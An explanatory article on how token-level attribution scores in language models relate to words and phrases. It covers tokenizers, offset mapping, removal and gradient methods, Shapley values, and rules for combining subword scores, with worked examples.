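# Subwords, words and phrases as units of attribution in language models

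## What a token attribution score is attached to

Feature attribution methods divide one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of the input that produced it. For a language model, the result usually looks like a sentence with a number under each part, positive where the part raised the output and negative where it lowered it. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) give a typical use in *Inseq*, a paper on the software library of that name. They had a model translate Turkish sentences about 49 occupations, all with a gender-neutral pronoun, into English. The model chose "she" five times. Two of the three attribution methods they ran tended to give the occupation more weight in the choice of pronoun where men or women dominate that occupation in US labour statistics, but the correlations were weak (0.25 and 0.22). The third method found no significant correlation.

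Token attribution scores belong to tokens, the units of text that a model reads. A token may be a whole word, a piece of one, a punctuation mark or a few bytes. Readers think in words and phrases, which do not always match tokens. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, an audit of models that return a decision in one step without writing any text, Delaunay (2026) notes that medical terms and blood pressure readings such as 68/40 often break into several fragments. A doctor reads 68/40 as one alarming fact, but a token-level attribution method scores each fragment separately.

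### How a tokenizer splits text

A tokenizer is a fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Every token comes from a finite list, the vocabulary, and for each entry the model stores a vector of numbers, the token's embedding.

Language models once used whole words as vocabulary entries. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) noted that translation models of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, and that a word-level model could neither translate nor produce a word outside its vocabulary. They instead spelled rare words out of smaller pieces, which they found by adapting byte pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994.

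BPE starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so common words tend to become single tokens while rare words stay in pieces. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026), most current open models use either a byte-level version, which starts from the 256 possible byte values so that every string has an encoding, or a tokenizer that falls back to bytes for text not in its vocabulary. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3.

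Two other algorithms, WordPiece and Unigram, appear often in the attribution literature. WordPiece, the tokenizer of BERT, resembles BPE but picks its merges to maximise the likelihood of the training data, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Unigram instead starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it by likelihood. Its pieces tend to follow the meaningful parts of words more closely than BPE's do, according to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026).

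BPE uses only counts, not grammar or meaning. Jumelet (2020), in *diagNNose*, gives an example from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps "confuse" as a single token but splits "confuses" into "conf" and "uses". A linguist would split it into "confuse" and the ending "s". The tokenizer instead cuts through the stem, and the second piece happens to look like a different English word. Both "conf" and "uses" are subword pieces here, meaning tokens that are only part of a word.

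The split complicated Jumelet's experiments, which tested whether models prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject by comparing the probabilities of, say, "approve" and "approves". "Confuse" and "confuses" can't be compared directly, because one form takes a single prediction and the other takes two. Jumelet therefore kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens. Someone explaining a prediction about a given text can rarely do this, because they can't choose its words.

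Tokens can also be larger than words. Most tokenizers split text into words, numbers and punctuation before running the merges, so a token can't span two words. Some recent tokenizers, such as SuperBPE, let later merges cross those boundaries, which produces multi-word tokens. Some models have no fixed tokenizer and read bytes or characters directly.

### What the score is a score of

An attribution divides a single number among the tokens, and someone has to choose that number. It is usually a logit, the raw value a model computes for a class or a next token before converting these values into probabilities. It can also be the probability itself, or the difference between the values for two candidates, which helps explain why the model wrote one word and not another. The library by Sarti and colleagues supports all three. A token's score for the probability of "she" can differ from its score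 for the difference between "she" and "he", because the two scores measure effects on different quantities.

An attribution also needs a point of comparison, the baseline: an input that stands for the absence of information. Write $f(x)$ for the chosen output on the input $x$ and $f(x')$ for the output on the baseline $x'$. An attribution score $\phi_i$ is then a number saying how much unit $i$ contributed to $f(x)$ relative to $f(x')$. The scores are additive, or complete, if

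$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, calls this equation the closest thing the field has to a universal target. The equation matters particularly for words, because adding up the scores of a word's pieces only has a clear meaning if the scores are shares of some total.

In his study of subject-verb agreement, Jumelet gave DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa, the sentence "The athletes above Barbara" with the verb blanked out. The model wrongly preferred the singular "approves". Jumelet divided the logit of each verb form into one contribution per token plus one for the constants stored in the network, and the contributions summed to the logit. In his interpretation, the plural subject "athletes" contributed too little to outweigh the negative contributions of the other inputs.

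### Gradients, removal and Shapley values

One family of methods uses the gradient of the output with respect to an input number, which is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the number itself and takes one backward pass. It is additive only when the model is linear, and it can miss an effect where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, although raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

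Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance covered. Write $g_i(t)$ for the gradient with respect to input number $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line. The score is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct value of 1. Integrated gradients is additive for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and it takes roughly 20 to 300 gradient computations. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. Both gradient methods return many numbers per token, one for each coordinate of the embedding. Adding these numbers preserves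 the total, but taking the length of the vector, as Sarti and colleagues did in the translation study, loses both the sign and the total.

Removal methods need no access to the inside of the model. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one token at a time and records how much the output drops, which takes one run per token plus one on the full text. The token can be cut out, which makes its neighbours adjacent as in ordinary text, or replaced with a placeholder, which keeps every other token in its position but, as Delaunay notes, inserts a symbol that models trained to continue text were not shown in pre-training. Leave-one-out scores are generally not additive. They also do not capture redundancy. If two symptoms in a patient's note would each be enough for the model to answer "immediate", removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and both may score zero.

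Shapley values repair this by looking at every subset. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ tokens and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

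The bracket is the change in output when token $i$ is added to the tokens in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ if the tokens are added one by one in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in output from adding the token, over all orders. Leave-one-out keeps only the term in which the token is added last.

Shapley values are the only additive scores with three further properties: tokens with interchangeable effects get equal scores, a token that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of the scores for each. Calculating them exactly requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, and $d$ tokens have $2^d$ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 units, and a 40-token sentence would need more than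 a trillion runs. In practice, people estimate the values from a sample of subsets. KernelSHAP, a common estimator, runs the model on the sampled subsets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. On the small decision models in Delaunay's audit, 512 subsets took between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds per input.

Additivity fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients credits the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. The baseline matters just as much. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives 1/2 and 1/2 from the baseline $(0,0)$ but 0 and 1 from the baseline $(1,0)$. Such differences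 are also common outside toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A reader therefore needs to know the method, the baseline and the chosen output to interpret a set of token scores.

### "Not unhelpful"

A made-up model, small enough to check by hand, shows the role of words in token attribution. The model scores the sentiment of a text, with positive numbers for praise, and its tokenizer splits "not unhelpful" into "not", "un" and "helpful". Its output for each set of tokens kept is as follows.

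| Tokens kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| un | 0 |
| helpful | 2 |
| not + un | 0 |
| un + helpful | −2 |
| not + helpful | −1 |
| not + un + helpful | 1 |

The values are what an English speaker might expect. "Helpful" is praise, "unhelpful" is an equally strong complaint, "not helpful" is a milder complaint, and "not unhelpful" is faint praise. The total to divide is $1 - 0 = 1$.

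With three tokens the weights in the Shapley formula are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other token, and 1/3 for the set of both others. For "not" this gives

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac13(0-0) + \tfrac16(0-0) + \tfrac16(-1-2) + \tfrac13\bigl(1-(-2)\bigr) = 0.5.$$

Writing out the six orders of arrival gives all three values at once. Each row lists what the tokens add as they arrive.

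| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "un" adds | "helpful" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, un, helpful | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not, helpful, un | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| un, not, helpful | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| un, helpful, not | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| helpful, not, un | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| helpful, un, not | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The values are 0.5 for "not", 0 for "un" and 0.5 for "helpful", and they sum to 1 as they should. Leave-one-out on the same table gives 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 6, so they cannot be shares of the output.

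The prefix "un" scores zero because its effects cancel. It changes the output in three of the six orders, by 2, 2 and −4. Its effect depends on which tokens are already there, and interaction scores measure this dependence separately.

Suppose someone asks why the model found the phrase mildly positive. They see two words and expect a score for each, but the calculation has produced one for "not" and none for "unhelpful". They can't guess the missing score from the pieces either. The model gives "unhelpful" on its own a −2, yet neither "un" nor "helpful" has a negative score. They could apply a combining rule to the pieces' scores of 0 and 0.5, or go back to the model and treat "unhelpful" as one unit that is either present or absent. The Shapley formula takes its list of units as given, so it doesn't determine which to do.

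## Choosing the unit and finding its tokens

A unit is whatever receives one score in an explanation. It can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence or a slot in a prompt template, and the choice depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

Single tokens suit someone who suspects that the tokenizer is the problem. The Llama 3 tokenizer, for example, splits digits into groups of at most three before it runs any merges, so the model receives the year 2026 as "202" and "6". This rule appears in *llama : lookup word in vocab before doing BPE merges*, a code change to llama.cpp, a program for running language models. If the model gets a date or a sum wrong, separate scores for the two pieces may help explain the error. Someone who wants to know why a model classed a review as negative needs scores for whole words.

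The author of a prompt often thinks in phrases or slots. The tutorial for Captum, a PyTorch attribution library, uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The Llama 2 tokenizer can split "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m", and a score for "m" is hard to interpret. A score for "Palm" isn't much better, because the city is Palm Coast.

Sentences work better for long prompts. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) show this in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, using a prompt for recommending restaurant dishes that contains three worked examples. For a diner who likes cheese and can't eat eggs, the model recommended Quiche Lorraine. The sentence scores pointed to the analysis line of an example about onion soup. The next line of that example mistakenly told a diner who dislikes onions to try the soup. According to the Learning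 Interpretability Tool's tutorial on the same case, *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, the model answered correctly once the developer fixed that line.

The attribution method also limits the choice of unit. Gradient methods return one score per token, so they need a rule for combining scores to cover a larger unit, and they cannot score anything smaller than a token. Removal methods can score any stretch of text that one can take out and put back.

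### Mapping units to tokens

Mapping a unit to its tokens starts from the exact string that the model receives. The "fast" tokenizers in Hugging Face's Transformers library return a word index and an offset for each token. The offset is a pair of character positions that mark where the token starts and ends in the original string. The offsets still refer to the original string when a tokenizer cleans up the text first. For example, the uncased BERT tokenizer turns "Héllò" into "hello", so searching the original text for the token's letters would fail, but Hugging Face's *Components* explains that the library keeps track of the alignment through this step.

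Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers’ special powers* runs the cased BERT tokenizer on "My name is Sylvain and I work at Hugging Face in Brooklyn." Part of the output looks like this, with positions counted from zero and each end position excluded:

| Word | Word index | Tokens | Character positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sylvain | 3 | S, ##yl, ##va, ##in | 11–12, 12–14, 14–16, 16–18 |
| Hugging | 8 | Hu, ##gging | 33–35, 35–40 |
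| Face | 9 | Face | 41–45 |
| Brooklyn | 11 | Brooklyn | 49–57 |
| . | 12 | . | 57–58 |

To score words, one groups the tokens that share an index. To score the company name as a phrase, one takes all tokens between characters 33 and 45, which are "Hu", "##gging" and "Face".

Without offsets, people often read word boundaries from markers in the tokens themselves. WordPiece puts two hash signs in front of a piece that continues a word. GPT-2's tokenizer stores a space together with the word after it and displays the space as Ġ, so Ġ marks the start of a word. T5's SentencePiece tokenizer uses ▁ in the same way. Code written for one convention fails on another. Markers can also give the wrong boundaries within a single convention. GPT-2 splits "Hello, how" into "Hello", "," and "Ġhow", so a program that starts a new word only at Ġ would attach the comma to "Hello".

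The stored spaces also affect offsets. The thread *Qwen tokenizer, omit Ġ from offset_mapping* compares two tokenizers on "A girl is styling her hair." BERT places "girl" at 2–6, but Qwen3 places it at 1–6 because its token includes the space. One respondent proposes moving the start forward by one character, but the person who asked points out that this fails when a text has several spaces in a row.

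A more robust rule is to define each unit as a range of characters in the text and to assign a token to the unit that it overlaps. A token at positions $[s, e)$ overlaps a unit at $[a, b)$ if

$$\max(s, a) < \min(e, b).$$

Qwen's token at 1–6 overlaps "girl" at 2–6 but not "A" at 0–1, so no correction is necessary. Tokens made only of spaces or line breaks overlap no word but still receive scores, so they need to be assigned either to the preceding word or to a separate unit for layout.

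Defining the ranges yourself also avoids relying on the tokenizer's definition of a word. The word index counts the chunks from pre-tokenization, the rough split that comes before the merges, as a reply in the forum thread *What is a "word"?* explains. "I'll" is one chunk for a tokenizer that splits only at spaces and two for one that also splits at punctuation. Llama 3's rule splits the blood pressure reading 68/40 into "68", "/" and "40", but a doctor needs one range that covers all three. Punctuation can matter on its own, as in the review "Total waste of time!!", so it makes sense to give it its own unit unless it shares a token with a word. Such sharing can happen in Llama 3, whose rule keeps one preceding symbol, such as an opening bracket, in the same chunk as the word.

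### Special tokens and the final check

Most models also receive tokens that the user did not write. BERT's tokenizer adds one marker at the start and one at the end, with no word index and offsets of (0, 0). Chat models receive a template around each message, with markers for the speaker and the end of a turn. These tokens belong in a unit of their own. ferret, a Python library of explanation methods, gives the tokenizer's special tokens a score of zero when it runs SHAP, an implementation of Shapley values. Zeroing the scores is harmless if the special tokens stay in place in every run, because their effect is then never measured. If the baseline also changes these tokens, their scores are part of the total, and the remaining scores no longer sum to it once theirs are removed.

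The template must match the input the model receives. *Tokenization Gotchas* describes a case where training software produced three token ids for a short message ending and a server produced only two, leaving out the newline. It recommends decoding the ids back into text just before the model runs.

A final check should confirm that each token of the text, and each character other than a space, belongs to exactly one unit. For the sentence about Sylvain, the tokenizer returns 19 tokens. Two are markers, and the other 17 form 13 units (12 words and a full stop). These units contain 47 characters, which together with the 11 spaces between words equal the sentence's length of 58.

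The check finds real faults. In *tokenizer offset_mapping is incorrect*, Aflt98, a Llama 3.1 user, posted the output for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Every token started and ended at the same position, so every slice of the text was empty. Code that uses these offsets would assign no token to any word, possibly without an error message. The start positions (0, 3, 9, 15 and so on) were correct, so in this case one could use the start of the next token as each token's end. In its code, the AI hardware maker Cerebras calls Hugging Face's offset calculation for Llama 3 "buggy" and replaces it with its own.

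Offsets can look plausible even when the tokens are wrong. The changelog of Tokenicer (2025), a package that repairs tokenizer settings, lists a fault in which Llama-3-style tokenizers loaded from a local folder lost the space before every word. Comparing the decoded ids with the original text would reveal the missing spaces.

### Tokens that do not fit inside words

Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so the text doesn't show where a word ends. *Representation of Byte-Level Byte Pair Encoding Tokens* gives the Qwen3 tokens for 我是一个小型语言模型, "I am a small language model". The raw token strings are unreadable because the tokenizer displays each byte as a separate symbol, but they decode to 我, 是一个, 小型, 语言 and 模型. The last three are the words for "small", "language" and "model". The second token contains both "am" and "a", which a program that splits Chinese into words would separate.

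Some tokens are smaller than a character. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes. If a byte-level tokenizer has no entry for a rare character, it splits the character's bytes across two or three tokens, none of which decodes to readable text alone. Their scores belong to one character, so the smallest sensible unit is the whole group of tokens whose bytes form it.

English tokens can span several words too, if the tokenizer allows merges across spaces. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) allows these merges only in a second stage of training, which adds entries such as "_by_the_way" and "_in_the_long_run" to the vocabulary. BPE splits "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." into 13 tokens, while SuperBPE splits it into 7. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) reports training such tokenizers on one gigabyte of text in about ten minutes, over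 600 times faster than before.

If one token covers "by the way", the word "way" has no score of its own. The model looks up one embedding for the whole token, and a gradient method gives that embedding one score. Dividing that score among the three words would have no basis in the model. The overlap rule still works if one merges all the words that share a token into a single unit. This gives a sensible phrase for "by the way" but a less sensible one for "_position_of_the", another token that Liu and colleagues list, because "the" belongs with the noun after it.

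Liu and colleagues note that BPE trained without any restriction on spaces often joins the end of one word to the start of the next. If each word in a clause shares a token with its neighbour, merging the words that share tokens can turn the whole clause into one unit. It is then better to score words by removing them.

### How Captum and LIT define units

Captum has two kinds of text input. One treats every token as a unit. The other takes a template with slots, such as "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include", and a list of values for the slots. Only the values receive scores, and the fixed words between them are present in every run. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this template to explain the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing and −0.88 for hiking.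 These scores are effects on log-probabilities, so they can exceed 1.

Users can also group slots. The Captum tutorial groups the city with the state and the name with the pronoun, leaving three units. Exact Shapley values then need only $2^3 = 8$ subsets for each choice of replacement values. Captum's gradient methods for language models accept only token inputs, so users must use a removal method with templates.

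The Sequence Salience module in Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) computes a gradient score for every token, then groups the tokens into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, or into segments that the user defines with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). A segment's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Tenney and colleagues warn that long segments can look more important than their scores imply because they fill more of the screen with colour, though this caused little trouble in their case studies. *CafGa*, by Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, lets users set the segments by hand as well.

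The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) also offers LIME, which removes parts of the text at random and fits a linear model to the results. LIME splits the text at spaces, while LIT's gradient methods use the model's tokens. LIT's *Salience Maps for Text* warns that the two sets of scores are often not comparable for this reason. One should map both to the same character ranges before treating a difference between them as a disagreement about the model.

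### Removing a unit

Removal methods measure what the model does without a unit. The most natural way to remove a unit is to edit the text and run the tokenizer again. By default, Captum replaces the value of a template slot with an empty string, and ferret also passes edited strings to the model when it runs SHAP. But an edit can change the tokens next to it.

Take "Hello, how are both of you?" and delete the phrase "both of" but not the spaces around it. The result has two spaces between "are" and "you". Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows how three tokenizers split exactly this string before merging:

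| Tokenizer | Chunks of "Hello, how are  you?" |
|---|---|
| BERT | Hello · , · how · are · you · ? |
| GPT-2 | Hello · , · Ġhow · Ġare · Ġ · Ġyou · ? |
| T5 | ▁Hello, · ▁how · ▁are · ▁you? |

BERT and T5 ignore the extra space that deleting a phrase leaves behind, but GPT-2 turns it into a token that was not in the original text. The score for "both of" then mixes the effect of losing the phrase with the effect of gaining a space. Deleting one neighbouring space along with the words avoids this.

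That does not help at the start of a text. In "A girl is styling her hair.", Qwen3's tokenizer encodes "girl" as a token with a leading space. Deleting "A" and the space after it puts "girl" first, so the tokenizer can no longer use that token. The effect is larger with a superword tokenizer. Deleting "way" from "by the way" removes the three-word token and leaves "by the", for which the model may have a quite different embedding.

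Editing the token ids instead of the text avoids these problems. Replacing the unit's ids with a placeholder leaves the other tokens unchanged, but Miglani and colleagues caution that a model's outputs on such unusual inputs may not be accurate. One can also delete the ids. For GPT-2 this works well in the middle of a sentence, because each word's tokens include the space before it. Deleting the ids of "both of", for example, leaves exactly the tokens of "Hello, how are you?". But deletion can't split a superword token, and it leaves "girl" with its leading space at the start of the text, which is rare in ordinary input.

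A third option is to replace the unit with an alternative of the same kind. The Captum tutorial replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", which keeps the sentence grammatical. The score measures the effect of Palm Coast compared with Seattle. A different city could give a different score, so Captum can average over several. Grouping the city with the state, as the tutorial does, avoids producing "Seattle, FL".

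With any option, it is worth tokenizing a few edited texts and comparing the token ids outside the removed unit with the originals. Where they differ, the score includes the effect of the new tokens.

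## Combining subword scores into one word score

After grouping, each word has one or more subword scores, and a combining rule turns them into a single number. Sarti and colleagues call this kind of aggregation "fundamental but often overlooked". They explain their own approach in a footnote to their translation study.

The scores of a word's $m$ pieces are $s_1, \dots, s_m$. The table shows six common rules applied to three made-up words of three pieces each.

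| Rule | Formula | 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_i s_i$ | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i$ | 0.13 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Largest magnitude, sign kept | $s_k$ with $k = \arg\max_i \lvert s_i \rvert$ | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| First piece | $s_1$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sum of positive parts | $\sum_i \max(s_i, 0)$ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

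The rules can even disagree about the sign of a word's score. The word in the middle column lowered the output according to the sum, the mean and the largest magnitude, but raised it according to the other three.

### Sum and mean

Summing is the only one of these rules that keeps the scores additive. If the token scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and each token belongs to exactly one unit, the unit scores add up to the same total, because summing only regroups the terms. A word's score is then its share of the change in the output.

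*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) compares two classifiers that flag biased sentences in news articles and looks for the words that influence each one most. It adds up the SHAP values of a word's subwords, then averages the absolute values of these sums over all occurrences of the word. The order matters because subword values of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 give 0.4 if they are summed first and 1.4 if their absolute values are taken first. The top words for one of the classifiers include "heartlessness" and "flippantly", the kind of rare words that tokenizers tend to split. If the tokenizer split them here, averaging their subword values instead of adding them would have given them lower scores.

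The sum's main weakness is that opposite scores cancel. A word whose pieces score 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 gets the same 0.4 as a single-token word with that score, although two of its pieces had strong and opposite effects. Dividing the absolute value of the sum by the sum of the absolute values detects this, and here gives $0.4/1.4 = 0.29$. The ratio is 1 when all pieces have the same sign and close to 0 when they nearly cancel. When it is low, it helps to show the piece scores next to the word score.

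The sum also misses effects that the pieces have only as a whole word. In the made-up sentiment model, the sum for "unhelpful" is 0.5, although the word on its own scores −2.

The mean divides the sum by the number of pieces, which breaks additivity and lowers the scores of split words. If a one-piece word scores 0.5 and each piece of a three-piece word scores 0.2, the sum ranks the three-piece word first (0.6 against 0.5) and the mean ranks it second (0.2 against 0.5). The two words account for 1.1 of the output, but their means add up to 0.7. Rare names and technical terms are often split, so the mean lowers the scores of words that a reader often cares about.

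The mean is suited to measuring how concentrated an effect is, which can be useful for comparing sentences of very different lengths. Walker and Ewetz (2025) use it this way in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their method, CAGE, starts with a table of each earlier token's score for each token the model wrote. For each pair of sentences, it averages the scores that link the tokens of one to the tokens of the other.

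Averaging token scores can dilute a fact in a long sentence. If two tokens in a 20-token sentence score 1 and the rest score 0, the total is 2 but the mean is only 0.1. A four-token sentence with a total of 0.8 has a higher mean, 0.2. This could matter in one of Walker and Ewetz's own tests, where they inserted the distractor "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems. The distractor is only a few tokens long, so if it has a positive score, averaging raises that score relative to those of longer sentences. Their methods that remove whole sentences avoid the problem because they don't need to combine token scores.

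### Maximum, largest magnitude and first piece

Taking the maximum is a reasonable choice for comparisons with words that people have highlighted, because people mark the words that support a label and the maximum picks out the strongest support. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) gave each word the highest score among its pieces, then kept as many top-scoring words as people had marked. On film reviews, the two selections agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

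For other purposes the maximum has two problems. It discards most negative evidence, so a word with pieces at −0.9 and −0.1 gets −0.1, which is almost neutral. It also gives split words more chances at a high score. If the piece scores were pure noise, a three-piece word would outscore a one-piece word three times out of four, because each of the four pieces would be equally likely to have the highest score.

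Taking the score of largest magnitude and keeping its sign solves the problem with negative evidence. It is the default for merging tokens in Inseq (2023), the library by Sarti and colleagues. The rule is unstable when pieces have scores of opposite sign and similar magnitude. Pieces at 0.51 and −0.50 give 0.51, but if the first score drops to 0.49, the result is −0.50. The word goes from strong support to strong opposition, while the sum only moves from 0.01 to −0.01. Word scores computed this way also aren't additive, so they can't serve as shares of the output.

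When merging subwords, Inseq looks by default for the word-start marker ▁. If the tokens contain none, as with GPT-2's tokenizer, Inseq logs a warning and merges nothing, so the user has to pass the right marker.

The simplest shortcut is to keep the first subword's score and discard the rest. Sarti and colleagues did this in their Turkish study for occupations that span several tokens, such as "bilim insanı" (scientist, literally "science person"). The first token's score covers at most "science", so the correlations omit any influence the rest of the term had on the model.

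The shortcut is particularly doubtful for models that read from left to right, because they process the first piece before seeing the rest of the word. Sarti and colleagues themselves reproduce the finding that when GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", its internal activations at the last token of the subject play an important part in recalling the fact. This result concerns activations, not scores for input tokens, but it gives a reason to expect that the first piece often carries too little information.

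### Dropping the negative scores

Some methods set negative scores to zero, usually to produce shares that add up to 100%. Signed scores make poor shares because the results can be negative or exceed 100%. If three words scored 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1, their shares of the 0.4 total would be 200%, −125% and 25%.

When a word has several pieces, dropping negative scores before summing can give a different result from dropping them afterward. For a word with pieces at 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1, dropping first gives 0.9 and summing first gives 0.4. Dropping first also lets noise raise the scores of split words. A word with pieces at 0.3 and −0.3 gets 0.3, while a single-token word with no effect gets 0. Summing first gives both words 0.

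Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution scores can separate passages that gave a model new information from passages whose content it already knew. For two attribution methods, they turned the scores into fractions of the total and checked whether a passage had more than an equal share, which was one sixth for their six passages. For two others, they compared each passage's normalised positive score with a baseline without any context. The methods could not reliably separate the two kinds of passage. An equal share is a reasonable threshold for their passages, which were cut to about the same length. For words, it would favour those with more subwords, at least when positive scores are added up.

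### Scores without a sign

Gradient norms, the lengths of the tokens' gradient vectors, need separate treatment. They are never negative and don't add up to the model's output, so summing them across a word's subwords doesn't preserve a total.

Suppose a word has two pieces with gradient norms of 3 and 4. The sum is 7, the maximum is 4, and the joint norm is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5.$$

Each of these scores limits how fast the output can change under small changes to the embeddings. The limit is 4 if only one of the two embeddings may move by a unit distance, and 7 if both may. If both may move but their combined change, treated as one long vector, has length at most 1, the limit is 5. The joint norm therefore treats the word as the original norm treats a token, which makes it the most natural choice.

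The scores also grow differently with the number of pieces. For four pieces with a norm of 1 each, the sum is 4, the joint norm is 2 and the maximum is 1. Norms are never negative, so every extra piece increases the sum, even if it matters very little. The joint norm grows too, but only with the square root of the number of pieces when the pieces have equal norms.

The Sequence Salience module in the Learning Interpretability Tool shows word scores by default. It sums token scores whether they come from gradient times input or from the gradient norm. With gradient norms, summing can favor longer segments. A sentence of 40 tokens at 0.1 each gets 4, while a key phrase of three tokens at 1 each gets 3.

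Tenney and colleagues see little practical harm in this, partly because short segments such as punctuation did not get high scores in their case studies. This anecdotal observation is weak evidence, because short segments would also get low scores if the sum favoured long ones. When segments differ a lot in length, gradient times input is the safer of the two options.

When the scores are norms, it also matters whether the subwords are combined before or after each vector is reduced to a number. Sarti and colleagues give the example of "Explanation", which a tokenizer might split into "Expl" and "anation". Inseq can merge their vectors coordinate by coordinate, then reduce the result to a single number.

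For gradient times input and integrated gradients, it doesn't matter whether one combines the subwords before or after reducing each vector to a single number, as long as one sums at both steps. For norms, the order matters. If a word's two subwords have gradient vectors of lengths 3 and 4, the length of their sum is 7 when they point in the same direction, 5 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Inseq's default rule instead keeps the value with the larger magnitude in each coordinate, which gives a length between 4 and 5. Anyone who reports "the L2 norm" for a word should therefore also give the order of the steps.

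### How much the choice changes

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution method that splits every vector inside a language model into one part per input token and carries these parts through the layers. The parts always add up to the original vector, so the token scores add up to the logit of the predicted token. To score a word, Hong and colleagues give all of its pieces one shared part from the first layer on, instead of adding up the pieces' scores at the end. With this method, one can compare the two ways of scoring a word on a current type of language model.

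One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The tokenizer splits the first name into "Daniel" (−0.01) and "le" (1.31), and the surname into "Dar" (2.00), "rie" (2.69) and "ux" (1.36). Applying the combining rules to these published scores gives the word scores below, with each word's rank among the seven in brackets.

| Rule | Danielle | Darrieux |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.30 (4th) | 6.05 (2nd) |
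| Mean | 0.65 (7th) | 2.02 (3rd) |
| Maximum | 1.31 (4th) | 2.69 (2nd) |
| First piece | −0.01 (7th) | 2.00 (3rd) |
| One shared part from the start | 1.85 (4th) | 4.12 (2nd) |

"Tongue" ranks first under every rule. Under the mean and first-piece rules, "mother" overtakes the surname, and the first name drops to last place, below "The" and "is". The sum and the maximum rank the two names the same as the shared part does, but the scores differ considerably. The sum is 47% higher than the shared-part score for the surname and 30% lower for the first name.

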